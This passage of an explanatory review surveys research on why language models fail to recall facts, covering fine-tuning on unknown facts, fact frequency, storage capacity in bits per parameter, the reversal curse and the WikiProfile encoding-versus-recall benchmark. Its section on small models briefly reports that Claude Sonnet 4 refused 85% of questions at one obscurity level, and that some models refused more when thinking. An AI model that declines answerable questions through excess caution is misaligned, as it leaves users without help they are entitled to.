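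Gekhman and colleagues then built fine-tuning sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts. They tested the resulting models on other questions, for which the models had to rely on pretraining. The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when a model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it did worse on the test. A simple formula fits most of the variation:

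accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the set is known and half unknown, learning all the known examples adds about 3.7 points of accuracy, and then learning all the unknown ones takes away about 4.2. The measured fall for such a set was almost the same, from 43.0% to 38.8%. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on facts that the model had always got right before fine-tuning fell much further, from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% by the end.

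Gekhman and colleagues take this as support for the view that models get most of their facts from pretraining. But another of their results counts against the idea that pretraining also determines how well models recall those facts. They fine-tuned one model on facts it had always recalled and another on facts it had recalled only with some prompts. On other facts of the second kind, the second model scored 69.9% and the first scored 60.1%. Neither training set contained the tested facts, so the difference must come from how well the models could retrieve facts they already had.

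This study used only one model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in three others. In the smallest, accuracy on known facts outside the training set reached 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. There was no such fall when the researchers left the unknown facts out of training.

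They also found that the damage is avoidable. They used self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving its predictions away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned almost as many new facts, and the loss shrank to about 2 points.

Kaplan and colleagues' explanation is that new facts interfere with old ones about similar things. They taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes for names. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million realistic names, its accuracy on known facts about real places fell by 39 points, but with codes it fell by at most 4. Kaplan and colleagues model this by treating the parameters as a single store in which each place has a key, the model's internal representation of its name. Learning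 a new fact changes the scores of an old place's possible answers in proportion to the overlap between the two places' keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece as Milan's country.

Fine-tuning can add many facts, given enough repetition. Post-training usually adds few because developers put few into it, not because it can't add more.

Kaplan and colleagues also give some of the best evidence for separating facts from the skill of using them. When they updated only the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, the model learned the question format and kept its accuracy on other known facts at 93%, but it learned only 1% of the unknown facts. When they updated only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, it learned 94% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on other known facts was 78%. The skill here is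 answering short questions, which is much simpler than solving a clinical case.

Ordinary instruction data also contain facts the model doesn't know. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) checked a widely used set of responses against a base model with 4 billion parameters. The model couldn't consistently recall about a fifth of the claims that depended on stored knowledge. They removed those claims, trained the model on the rest and asked it for biographies of 500 people. The share of claims supported by Wikipedia rose from 36% to 56%, but the model declined 252 of the requests instead of 4, and the number of supported claims fell by half.

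### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

The common explanation implies that once a model has stored a fact, recalling it takes no further skill. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by teaching a model how to respond to requests before teaching it the facts.

The experiment used 2,000 invented pairs of countries and capitals, split in half. It mainly used Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. In the first stage, one copy of the model trained on 1,000 of the pairs written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy trained on the same pairs in five forms: the statement, a label ("Capital of A: B."), a question, a short dialogue and an instruction. Both copies trained on the same amount of text.

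In the second stage, both copies received the same training on the other 1,000 pairs, each of which now appeared only as a statement, about eleven times. Jang and colleagues then tested both copies on 300 of these new facts with several kinds of prompt. Apart from the statement, none of the prompts had appeared in either stage. The results are averages over eight runs.

| Prompt | Copy trained first on statements | Copy trained first on five forms |
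|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |

Both copies had encoded nearly all the new capitals, meaning that each could reproduce them in a context like the text it had learned them from. Only the copy with practice in several forms could also retrieve them from a list item. The other copy still scored 0.0% after training four times as long on the new facts.

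However, the practice didn't carry over very far. The list item is almost the same as the first-stage label, with a dash in front. The five-form copy also failed most of the time on "X's capital is", which looks less like anything in the practice.

Jang and colleagues then tested whether the practice answers had to be correct. They trained another copy on labels that paired every country with some other country's capital. After the usual second stage, this copy retrieved 63.9% of the new capitals from the list item. When the practice used currencies instead of capitals, the figure was 90.0%. Wrong answers about other countries can't have taught the model the capitals in the test, so it must have learned something about how to respond to that kind of prompt.

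### Changing the state before the answer

Jang and colleagues examined the model's internal computations to find out what the practice had changed. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. The model uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict the answer.

The researchers ran the copy trained only on statements on "The capital of X is", which it completes correctly, and saved the last token's hidden state from an early layer. They then ran the same copy on the list item, which it gets wrong, and replaced the last token's hidden state with the saved one. Accuracy on the list item rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap reduced accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Swapping in a random state of the same size had no effect on the list item.

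The saved state works even when it can't contain the right capital, so the effect doesn't depend on the state supplying the answer. A state saved from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1%, and one from a prompt about a currency reached 94.6%. These states seem to make the model retrieve whatever fact the rest of the prompt calls for.

Much of the result in this condition depends on the last word. Ending the list item in "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy to 94.8% without any intervention. Even a state from "The weather today is" restored 73.4% at the same layer, but almost nothing two layers later. The statement-only copy had apparently learned to produce a capital after a particular sequence of words.

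In a last experiment, Jang and colleagues trained the model on the same statements as before, but shifted its hidden state before each answer towards the state that other forms of request produce. They removed the shift for testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after training without a shift and 10.0% after training with a random one. So the model's hidden state while it learns a fact affects which prompts can retrieve the fact later.

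### What this means for the common explanation

The experiment supports separating facts from the skill of using them, since two copies that had encoded the same facts differed by 98 points on one prompt. But this skill is part of recall. To answer "What is the half-life of iodine-131?", a model needs both the stored fact and a learned way of getting from that kind of question to the fact. It is therefore too simple to say that recall comes from pretraining and application from post-training. The claim about application is also doubtful, because GPT-4 did as well on exams before RLHF as after it.

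A model can also learn the skill of retrieval before post-training. Web pages contain many quizzes, lists and answered questions, and Olmo 3's base model had already seen instruction data in midtraining. Qwen2.5-1.5B, another model that Jang and colleagues tested, got 60.3% on the list item without any special practice, while the two other models they added scored below 5%. Jang and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on what a model has already learned about a form of request.

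The largest model tested had only about 1.5 billion parameters, and most of the facts were invented, each taught in one fixed sentence. The capital of a real country appears in many different sentences, which may make it easier to retrieve. The training order was also unusual because the practice came before the facts, whereas models usually learn most facts before post-training. Today's leading models have seen so many kinds of question that a colon is unlikely to make them fail, so this failure probably explains few of their wrong answers on AA-Omniscience.

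## The view that facts are hard because they are many, rare and cannot be derived

Another view is that specific facts would be harder for models than reasoning regardless of post-training, because a model can often reconstruct a forgotten rule from other things it has learned but can't do this for a birth date.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example of each kind of question. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten tries it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, which can't be worked out step by step, and it gave three different wrong dates.

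Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, calls a fact incompressible if nobody can derive it from other facts or from regularities in language. A model may be able to narrow such a fact down, but knowing that a university was probably founded between 1500 and 2025 still leaves about 500 candidate years. A method for solving equations, in contrast, applies to any number of problems. Li argues that better training can therefore improve reasoning in a model of fixed size, while every additional fact takes up more of its parameters.

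This view predicts a gap for rare facts but not for common ones, which fits GPT-4's good recall on the neurology exam.

### How often a fact appears in the training text

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted how many pretraining documents were relevant to each question in TriviaQA. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

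On Natural Questions, Kandpal and colleagues found that people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on questions about the rarest facts. Models that received the right paragraph with the question also did best on these. This suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder.

They also tested whether repetition causes better recall by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on those with few, which the model had mostly got wrong the first time. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text, so the second model was slightly worse overall, but the comparison is still good evidence that repetition improves recall.

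Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found a similar pattern with PopQA, a set of questions built from 14,000 facts in the Wikidata database. They used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often people write about a subject. Models did better on popular subjects for almost every kind of fact. An exception was the subject's country, which models can often guess from a name.

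Page views measure the popularity of the subject, though, and a popular subject can still have rare facts. Li compared questions about the names of institutions and places with questions about when they were founded. The models averaged 30% on names and 26% on years for obscure subjects, but 73% on names and only 47% on years for prominent ones. Li's explanation is that thousands of pages may name a famous bridge while only a few give the year it opened. Only 39 questions were about prominent subjects, but the result fits the ListQA questions about Bruno Mars, which asked for little-known facts about a famous singer.

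### How many facts fit in the parameters

A model has a limited number of parameters, so it can store only a limited number of facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated this limit in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one item out of M equally likely items takes log₂ M bits. A century has about 36,525 days, so a date within a known century takes about 15 bits.

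Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a place of work. The researchers generated most of these details at random, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained, and a model could not work out one person's details from another's.

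Allen-Zhu and Li then measured how far each model had narrowed down the details. A birth date had 67,200 possible values, or about 16 bits. If a model gives the correct date a probability of one quarter, it is 2 bits short of certainty, so it has stored about 14. They added up the stored bits, including those for the people's names, and divided by the number of parameters. The best models of each size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3.

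The models reached this figure only when the training text repeated each fact about 1,000 times, usually in varied wording. With 100 repetitions, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 16 billion bits. If it stored only dates, the limit would be

16 billion bits ÷ 15 bits per date ≈ 1.07 billion dates

A real model could store far fewer dates, because it must also store grammar, arithmetic, code and the names that go with the dates. If each date took a sentence of 20 tokens and appeared 1,000 times, a billion dates would need 20 trillion tokens of training text, more than three times the length of Olmo 3's main pretraining text. If each date appeared only 100 times, the storage limit would fall to about half a billion dates.

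Irrelevant text reduces the limit much further. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li made seven out of every eight training tokens "junk" and repeated the useful facts 100 times. The models stored a twentieth as much useful information as they did without the junk. If the same loss applied to the model with 8 billion parameters, it could store about 27 million dates.

Allen-Zhu and Li avoided much of this loss by putting a special token in front of the useful text. The models then stored about half as much as they would have without the junk, instead of a twentieth. They had the same number of parameters with and without the token, so much of the loss came from how training used those parameters.

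Lack of space also can't easily explain why models miss facts that are in Wikipedia. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a model with 7 billion parameters at a limit of 2 bits per parameter. Under that limit, Gemma 4 31B would have plenty of room for those facts, even with a lot of other material to store, yet it scored only 22 on ListQA's plain lists without the Wikipedia page. Too few repetitions, competition from other text or trouble retrieving the facts seem more likely explanations.

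The estimate also comes from models with at most half a billion parameters, trained on text much more uniform than the web. It is a useful guide only to the order of magnitude for larger models.

### When a fact appears only once

Some facts appear so rarely that the training text misses many others of the same kind. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this to prove a lower limit on how often certain models state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their result is

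error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, each a question with a response. The singleton rate, s, is the share of those examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training set. E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. δ measures miscalibration, roughly how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training text. The inequality holds with a probability of at least 99%.

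The proof applies to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each answer is written in only one way, and that questions appear with the same frequencies in testing as in training.

The result is useful only if δ is also small. Kalai and colleagues argue that it usually is after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could improve its next-token predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

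Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is then 20%. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points, and the third subtracts about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore answer at least about 18% of birthday questions wrongly. With only 10,000 statements and the same singleton rate, the third term would be about 90 points, making the lower bound negative and therefore uninformative.

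The 2023 version has a similar weakness. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, it becomes uninformative when the training text is too large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it, unless a further assumption holds.

The singleton rate estimates how much is missing from the training text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements appear only once, about 20% of future birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. A model that guesses a date for one of these people will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

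The errors that this proof predicts therefore come from facts absent from the training text, not from the singletons. A model could memorise every singleton and the lower limit on errors would still hold. The proof explains why a base model makes up a birthday when the real one wasn't in its training text, but it doesn't show that facts seen once are hard to recall.

A model can escape the limit by abstaining, because "I don't know" counts as a valid response. A model that always abstains makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated, so the proof still holds. The training text nearly always gives a date, so δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side of the inequality is negative. Post-training doesn't have to preserve calibration, so it can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think the main obstacle to this is that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help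 the score.

Abstaining reduces the number of wrong answers without adding any right ones, so it wouldn't raise a model's accuracy on recall questions.

### Small models that reason well

If facts need more parameters and reasoning depends more on good training, some small models should reason well and recall poorly, as GPT-OSS-20B does. With thinking on, it solved 81% of the MATH problems, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it answered 6.7% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, the test from which Google's researchers developed SimpleQA Verified. The larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 16.8%, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 23.4%. GPT-OSS-20B answered 91.4% of the questions wrongly, so declining to answer explains almost none of its low score. OpenAI writes that it expected this result because smaller models have less world knowledge.

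The Chinese company DeepSeek has compared two much larger models. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), that model reasons about as well as the older DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about a third of the parameters. On SimpleQA Verified, however, its base model scored 42.3%, compared with 55.2% for the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The base model of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is smaller still, scored 30.1%. Post-training can't have caused these differences, because all three scores come from base models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) attributes the gap in knowledge between V4-Flash and V4-Pro to the number of parameters.

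Li tested the idea on many more models, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and later removing 89 that were ambiguous or faulty. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy. For models of a fixed size, accuracy on these questions rose by about 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their scores on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month.

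This is probably the best evidence for the view, although Li's method makes a link between recall and size more likely to appear. Li assigned questions to levels by testing them on six models of increasing size, and dropped any question that a smaller model got right and a larger one missed. SimpleQA's questions were not filtered this way, and the results on them show nearly the same pattern, with a gain of only 0.03 points a month at a fixed size, but Li had scores for only ten models.

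Mixture-of-experts models provide another test, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Among 41 of these models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in recall, while the number used per token explained 41%. This fits the idea that facts are spread across all the parameters, including those the model doesn't use for a given token.

Post-training also affects measured recall, even if it doesn't create the basic difference between small and large models. Nemotron-70B has 70 billion parameters but recalled as many facts as Li would expect from a model with about 490 billion. Li links this to Nvidia's heavy use of RLHF. Post-training can also lower a score by making a model more cautious. On one of the harder levels, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

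### Scaling and disputed facts

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested recall of facts on which sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others give 27 August. They collected 1,094 questions about such facts from web documents that a standard quality filter would have removed, and checked that independent sources supported both answers.

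Recall is complete if the model gives both accounts and no wrong answers, partial if it gives only one account and no wrong answers, and failed if it gives neither account or any wrong answer. The results for Qwen3.5 models with thinking on were as follows.

| Parameters | Complete recall | Partial recall | Failed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.65% | 17.00% | 81.35% |
| 9 billion | 12.25% | 46.25% | 41.50% |
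| 27 billion | 19.47% | 55.48% | 25.05% |
| 122 billion | 28.24% | 57.22% | 14.53% |
| 397 billion | 32.27% | 59.23% | 8.50% |

Complete recall rises about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but it is a demanding measure, because a model that has stored both dates may still give only the one it treats as standard. The fall in failed recall, from 81% to under 9%, is therefore better evidence that larger models recall more facts.

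The study also suggests that models need to see each version of a fact repeatedly to recall it. Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each account in a public collection of web text. Models failed completely less often when more documents supported the more common account, and they gave both accounts more often when more documents supported the rarer one. The models' own training text may have had different counts, so these are only associations.

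These results are more encouraging about scaling than the 2022 work. On PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions, Mallen and colleagues found accuracies of 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 16% for one with 20 billion and 19% for a version of GPT-3. They concluded that scaling mainly improves recall of popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues found steady gains on rare facts, but estimated that to match people on rare questions from Natural Questions, a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over 600,000 times as many as the largest open model in Li's study.

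Li's results at different levels of obscurity may explain why the earlier tests found so little improvement. At each level, accuracy stays low until models reach a certain size, then climbs. A tenfold increase in size adds about 30 percentage points at the fourth level, but only about 2 at the seventh and most obscure. The models of 2022 may have been too small, or trained on too little text, to answer PopQA's rarest questions. Larger models can therefore recall more rare facts and still miss most of the even rarer ones. The best models in Li's study answered only about 22% to 28% of questions at the most obscure level, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

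### Whether large models already hold the facts they miss

Most of this evidence measures what models answer, which can differ from what they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models encode nearly all the facts in its WikiProfile benchmark, including most of the rare ones, yet often fail to recall them. If so, a shortage of parameters can't explain those failures, and making models larger just to store more facts would do little to prevent them.

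Supporters of the storage view can reply that Calderon and colleagues also found more unencoded facts in smaller models, which may therefore lack many of the facts they fail to recall. Even for the largest models, the finding covers only the facts in one benchmark, and AA-Omniscience may well include more obscure ones.

Li also argues that if models had stored the most obscure facts but couldn't reach them, thinking should recover some. Across 30 pairs of models, thinking raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average, and the benefit disappeared at the most obscure level. But results varied widely around that average, partly because some models refused more questions when thinking. At the second most obscure level, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16.5% without thinking and 46.4% with it, a gain it could hardly have made unless its parameters already held many of those facts.

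Rarity could also make facts hard to recall even after a model has stored them, because a rare fact appears in fewer different sentences. Larger models may be better at recalling facts as well as storing them. The effects of frequency and size therefore fit both poor storage and poor recall. To tell the two apart, a tester has to check whether the model has encoded the facts it gets wrong.

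## The view that the facts are stored but hard to reach

A third view is that models have stored many of the facts they get wrong but can't retrieve them when asked. The most direct evidence comes from Calderon and colleagues, who tested 13 models for both storage and recall.

### Ten questions about each fact

The WikiProfile benchmark contains ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

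Two of the ten questions test whether a model has encoded the fact. One gives the model the article's text up to the answer and asks it to continue. Here the text describes the band's style, gives its city and year of formation, names the three other members and stops at "along with bassist". The other question uses much the same text but ends by asking for the bassist's name, because post-trained models don't always continue a text as expected. The article resembles pretraining data, so Calderon and colleagues treat a correct answer as evidence that the parameters contain the fact.

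Four closed-book questions then test whether the model knows the fact without seeing the article. Two forward questions give the name that comes first in the article (Love and Money) and ask for the later one (Bobby Paterson), while two reverse questions give Paterson and ask for the band. In each direction, one question is worded much like the article and the other is more conversational. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these, each with three plausible wrong options.

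Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, and an automatic check with Google Search removed facts whose questions had more than one possible answer. Each model answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the answers, and on a sample of 4,160 a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it 98.2% of the time. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

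A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding tasks without thinking. It counts as known only if the model passes all four closed-book questions. Together these rules give five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No, even with thinking |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking |
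| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

In the last case, the model may have worked out the answer from other facts, or the encoding tasks may have missed a fact it had stored.

### How much the models had encoded

The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for six of the models.

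| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

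GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. When answering without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26%.

Smaller models failed to store many more of the facts. Encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter one, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger lets it store more facts but doesn't necessarily make them easier to reach.

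The table only partly supports that conclusion. A model that has encoded more facts has more to recall, so its recall failures can increase even if it recalls a larger share of those facts. The smallest Gemma 3 model directly recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, the next two recalled 24% and 37%, and the largest recalled 47%. The larger models stored more facts and also recalled a much larger share of them.

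Rarity seems to hinder the recall of stored facts more than it hinders storage. Calderon and colleagues ranked articles by page views and compared facts from the most popular fifth with facts from the least popular fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a difference of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a difference of 21 points.

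### Either of two tasks, or all of four

Calderon and colleagues deliberately made the rule for "encoded" much easier to satisfy than the rule for "known". They argue that one success in any context shows that the fact is in the parameters, whereas a model that knows a fact should be able to give it regardless of the question's wording or direction. Both definitions are reasonable, but the gap between the two percentages depends partly on them.

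Suppose a model has a 93% chance of passing every task, with or without the article's text, and that its successes are independent. Then

share encoded = 1 − 0.07² = 99.5%

share known = 0.93⁴ = 75%

This model is equally good at the closed-book questions and the encoding tasks, yet it appears to have stored almost all the facts and lost access to a quarter of them. The result is close to Gemini 3 Pro's 98% and 72%.

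Real successes are correlated, so the effect is smaller than this. A model that can name the bassist when asked one way can probably do so when the wording changes slightly. If passing one task always meant passing the rest, both shares would be 93% and the gap would disappear.

GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. If success in one direction were independent of success in the other, it would have passed all four for 61%. If it had passed the forward questions whenever it passed the reverse ones, the figure would have been 74%. The actual figure was about 65%, which is closer to independence than to the strongest possible correlation. GPT-5 often recalled a fact in one direction but not the other, so requiring both lowered its score considerably.

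On forward questions alone, GPT-5 missed about 17% of the facts it had encoded, roughly half the 35% it missed under the full rule. The lower figure is probably a better estimate of how often it failed to reach a stored fact, since the forward questions have the same answers as the encoding tasks. The comparison is still slightly uneven, because the model had to pass both forward questions but only one encoding task.

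The uneven rules don't cause the difference between the directions, because each direction has two questions and the model must pass both. The same is true of the multiple-choice results. The rules also can't explain why models recall popular facts better than rare ones, because the same four questions test both kinds of fact.

However, the rules can make the recall gap between popular and rare facts look larger than the encoding gap. Suppose a model passes each task 96% of the time for popular facts and 89% of the time for rare ones, again independently. It would count as knowing 85% of the popular facts and 63% of the rare ones, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's recall figures, but its encoding rates would differ by only 1 point. Encoding rates near 100% also leave little room for a gap in percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro was 11 times as likely to lack a rare fact as a popular one, but among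 encoded facts, it was only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall a rare one.

Gemini 3 Pro's main problem with rare facts was recalling them, not storing them. Out of every 100 rare facts, it had not stored about 5, and it had stored about 35 others but failed to recall them directly.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described how a model that learns "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, one of which was that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The training text gave each fact in 30 wordings, always with the name and description in the same order.

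When the description came first in training, the model could supply the name 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it could supply the description 50.0% of the time, partly because descriptions are harder to match exactly. When tested in the reverse direction, it scored 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively. For facts learned with the name first, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name. Models can easily reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so these failures don't come from a general inability to reverse facts.

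Next-token prediction seems to be the cause. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B after A, but not A after B. For example, training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington makes the film more likely after her name, but doesn't make her name more likely after the film.

Training on both orders largely removes the problem. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports nearly identical accuracy in the two directions after such training. But many facts are too rare to appear in both orders, and Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens. They greatly improved performance on reversal tasks by training on each text a second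 time with its words in reverse order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

The problem also appears with real people. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the children, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The comparison favours the parent questions, because the child questions used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly. The gap for GPT-5 on WikiProfile is much smaller, at 9 points. GPT-5 is a newer model, and WikiProfile's reverse questions often include extra details so that only one answer fits.

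### Recognising an answer

This disadvantage disappears on multiple-choice questions. When models could choose from four options, Calderon and colleagues found that nine of the 13 did better on reverse questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. They argue that a model without the reverse association would struggle with reverse questions in any format. In a later account of the work, they call the reversal curse "a recall problem".

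Another experiment suggests a different explanation for the multiple-choice results. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six models on invented celebrities like Daphne Barrington, then tested the models with and without answer options. The table shows the range of scores across the models. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%.

| Order in training | Question gives | Without options | With four options |
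|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Description | 0.3–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Name | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description first | Description | 85–94% | 22–31% |

The second row matches the WikiProfile result, since the models could rarely produce the name but usually recognised it. The last row is stranger, because models that could produce the right name unaided did little better than chance at picking it from four names.

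Lin and colleagues propose that models start from the names in a question and recall what they know about each. When they asked four of the models to write down the relevant fact before choosing an answer, the models usually began with a name, even if they had learned the fact with the description first. This approach works only if training taught the model to go from names to descriptions. Otherwise it fails, even when the model could have answered the question without a list of options.

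A model could do the same on WikiProfile. One reverse question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The model can start from "Love and Money" and recall that Paterson was its bassist. This requires only the link from the band to Paterson, which is the order used in the article. Success on this question is therefore good evidence that the model has stored the fact in that order, but weak evidence that it has also stored the reverse link.

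Some of the "recall failures" on WikiProfile's reverse questions may occur because the model never stored the fact in that direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse and found little evidence that they produce a single representation of a fact that works in both directions. The models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. If ordinary models do too, they could have the entry for one direction and lack the one that the reverse question requires.

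Whether to call this a failure of storage or of recall depends on whether "A is B" and "B is A" count as one fact. GPT-5 still missed about 17% of its encoded facts on the forward questions, which don't raise this problem.

### The article text and the choice of facts

The encoding tasks give the model an average of 116 words of the article before the missing name. This text may help the model retrieve a stored fact, but it may also help the model guess. For example, a model with only a loose association between Bobby Paterson and the Glasgow music scene might produce his name when the text describes a Glasgow band that needed a bassist.

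Calderon and colleagues tried to limit guessing by leaving out answers that seemed easy to infer and by testing encoding without letting the models think first. The smallest Gemma 3 model passed at least one encoding task for only 14% of the facts, so the answers aren't obvious from the text alone. But a stronger model may be much better at guessing from clues in the text. A tester could estimate how much guessing contributes by running the same tasks on articles about events that happened after a model's training ended, because any correct answer would then be a guess.

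A model that has stored a fact may be able to produce it only after text very similar to the original, as happened with the invented capitals in Jang and colleagues' experiment. A user usually can't supply that text without already having the source.

The choice of facts also raises the encoding rates. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that language models were likely to have encoded, so that they could test small models too. They used the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which summarise a subject's main points and which other websites often repeat. The 95–98% figure therefore may not hold for rarer facts, such as many of those in AA-Omniscience and ListQA.

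### Facts that a model almost never states

Researchers can also look for stored facts without showing a model the original text. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models contain information about correct answers that doesn't appear in their responses. The study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

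For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then scored every distinct answer in several ways. For each scoring method, they calculated

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

where each pair consists of one correct and one incorrect answer, and the ranking is right if the correct answer gets the higher score.

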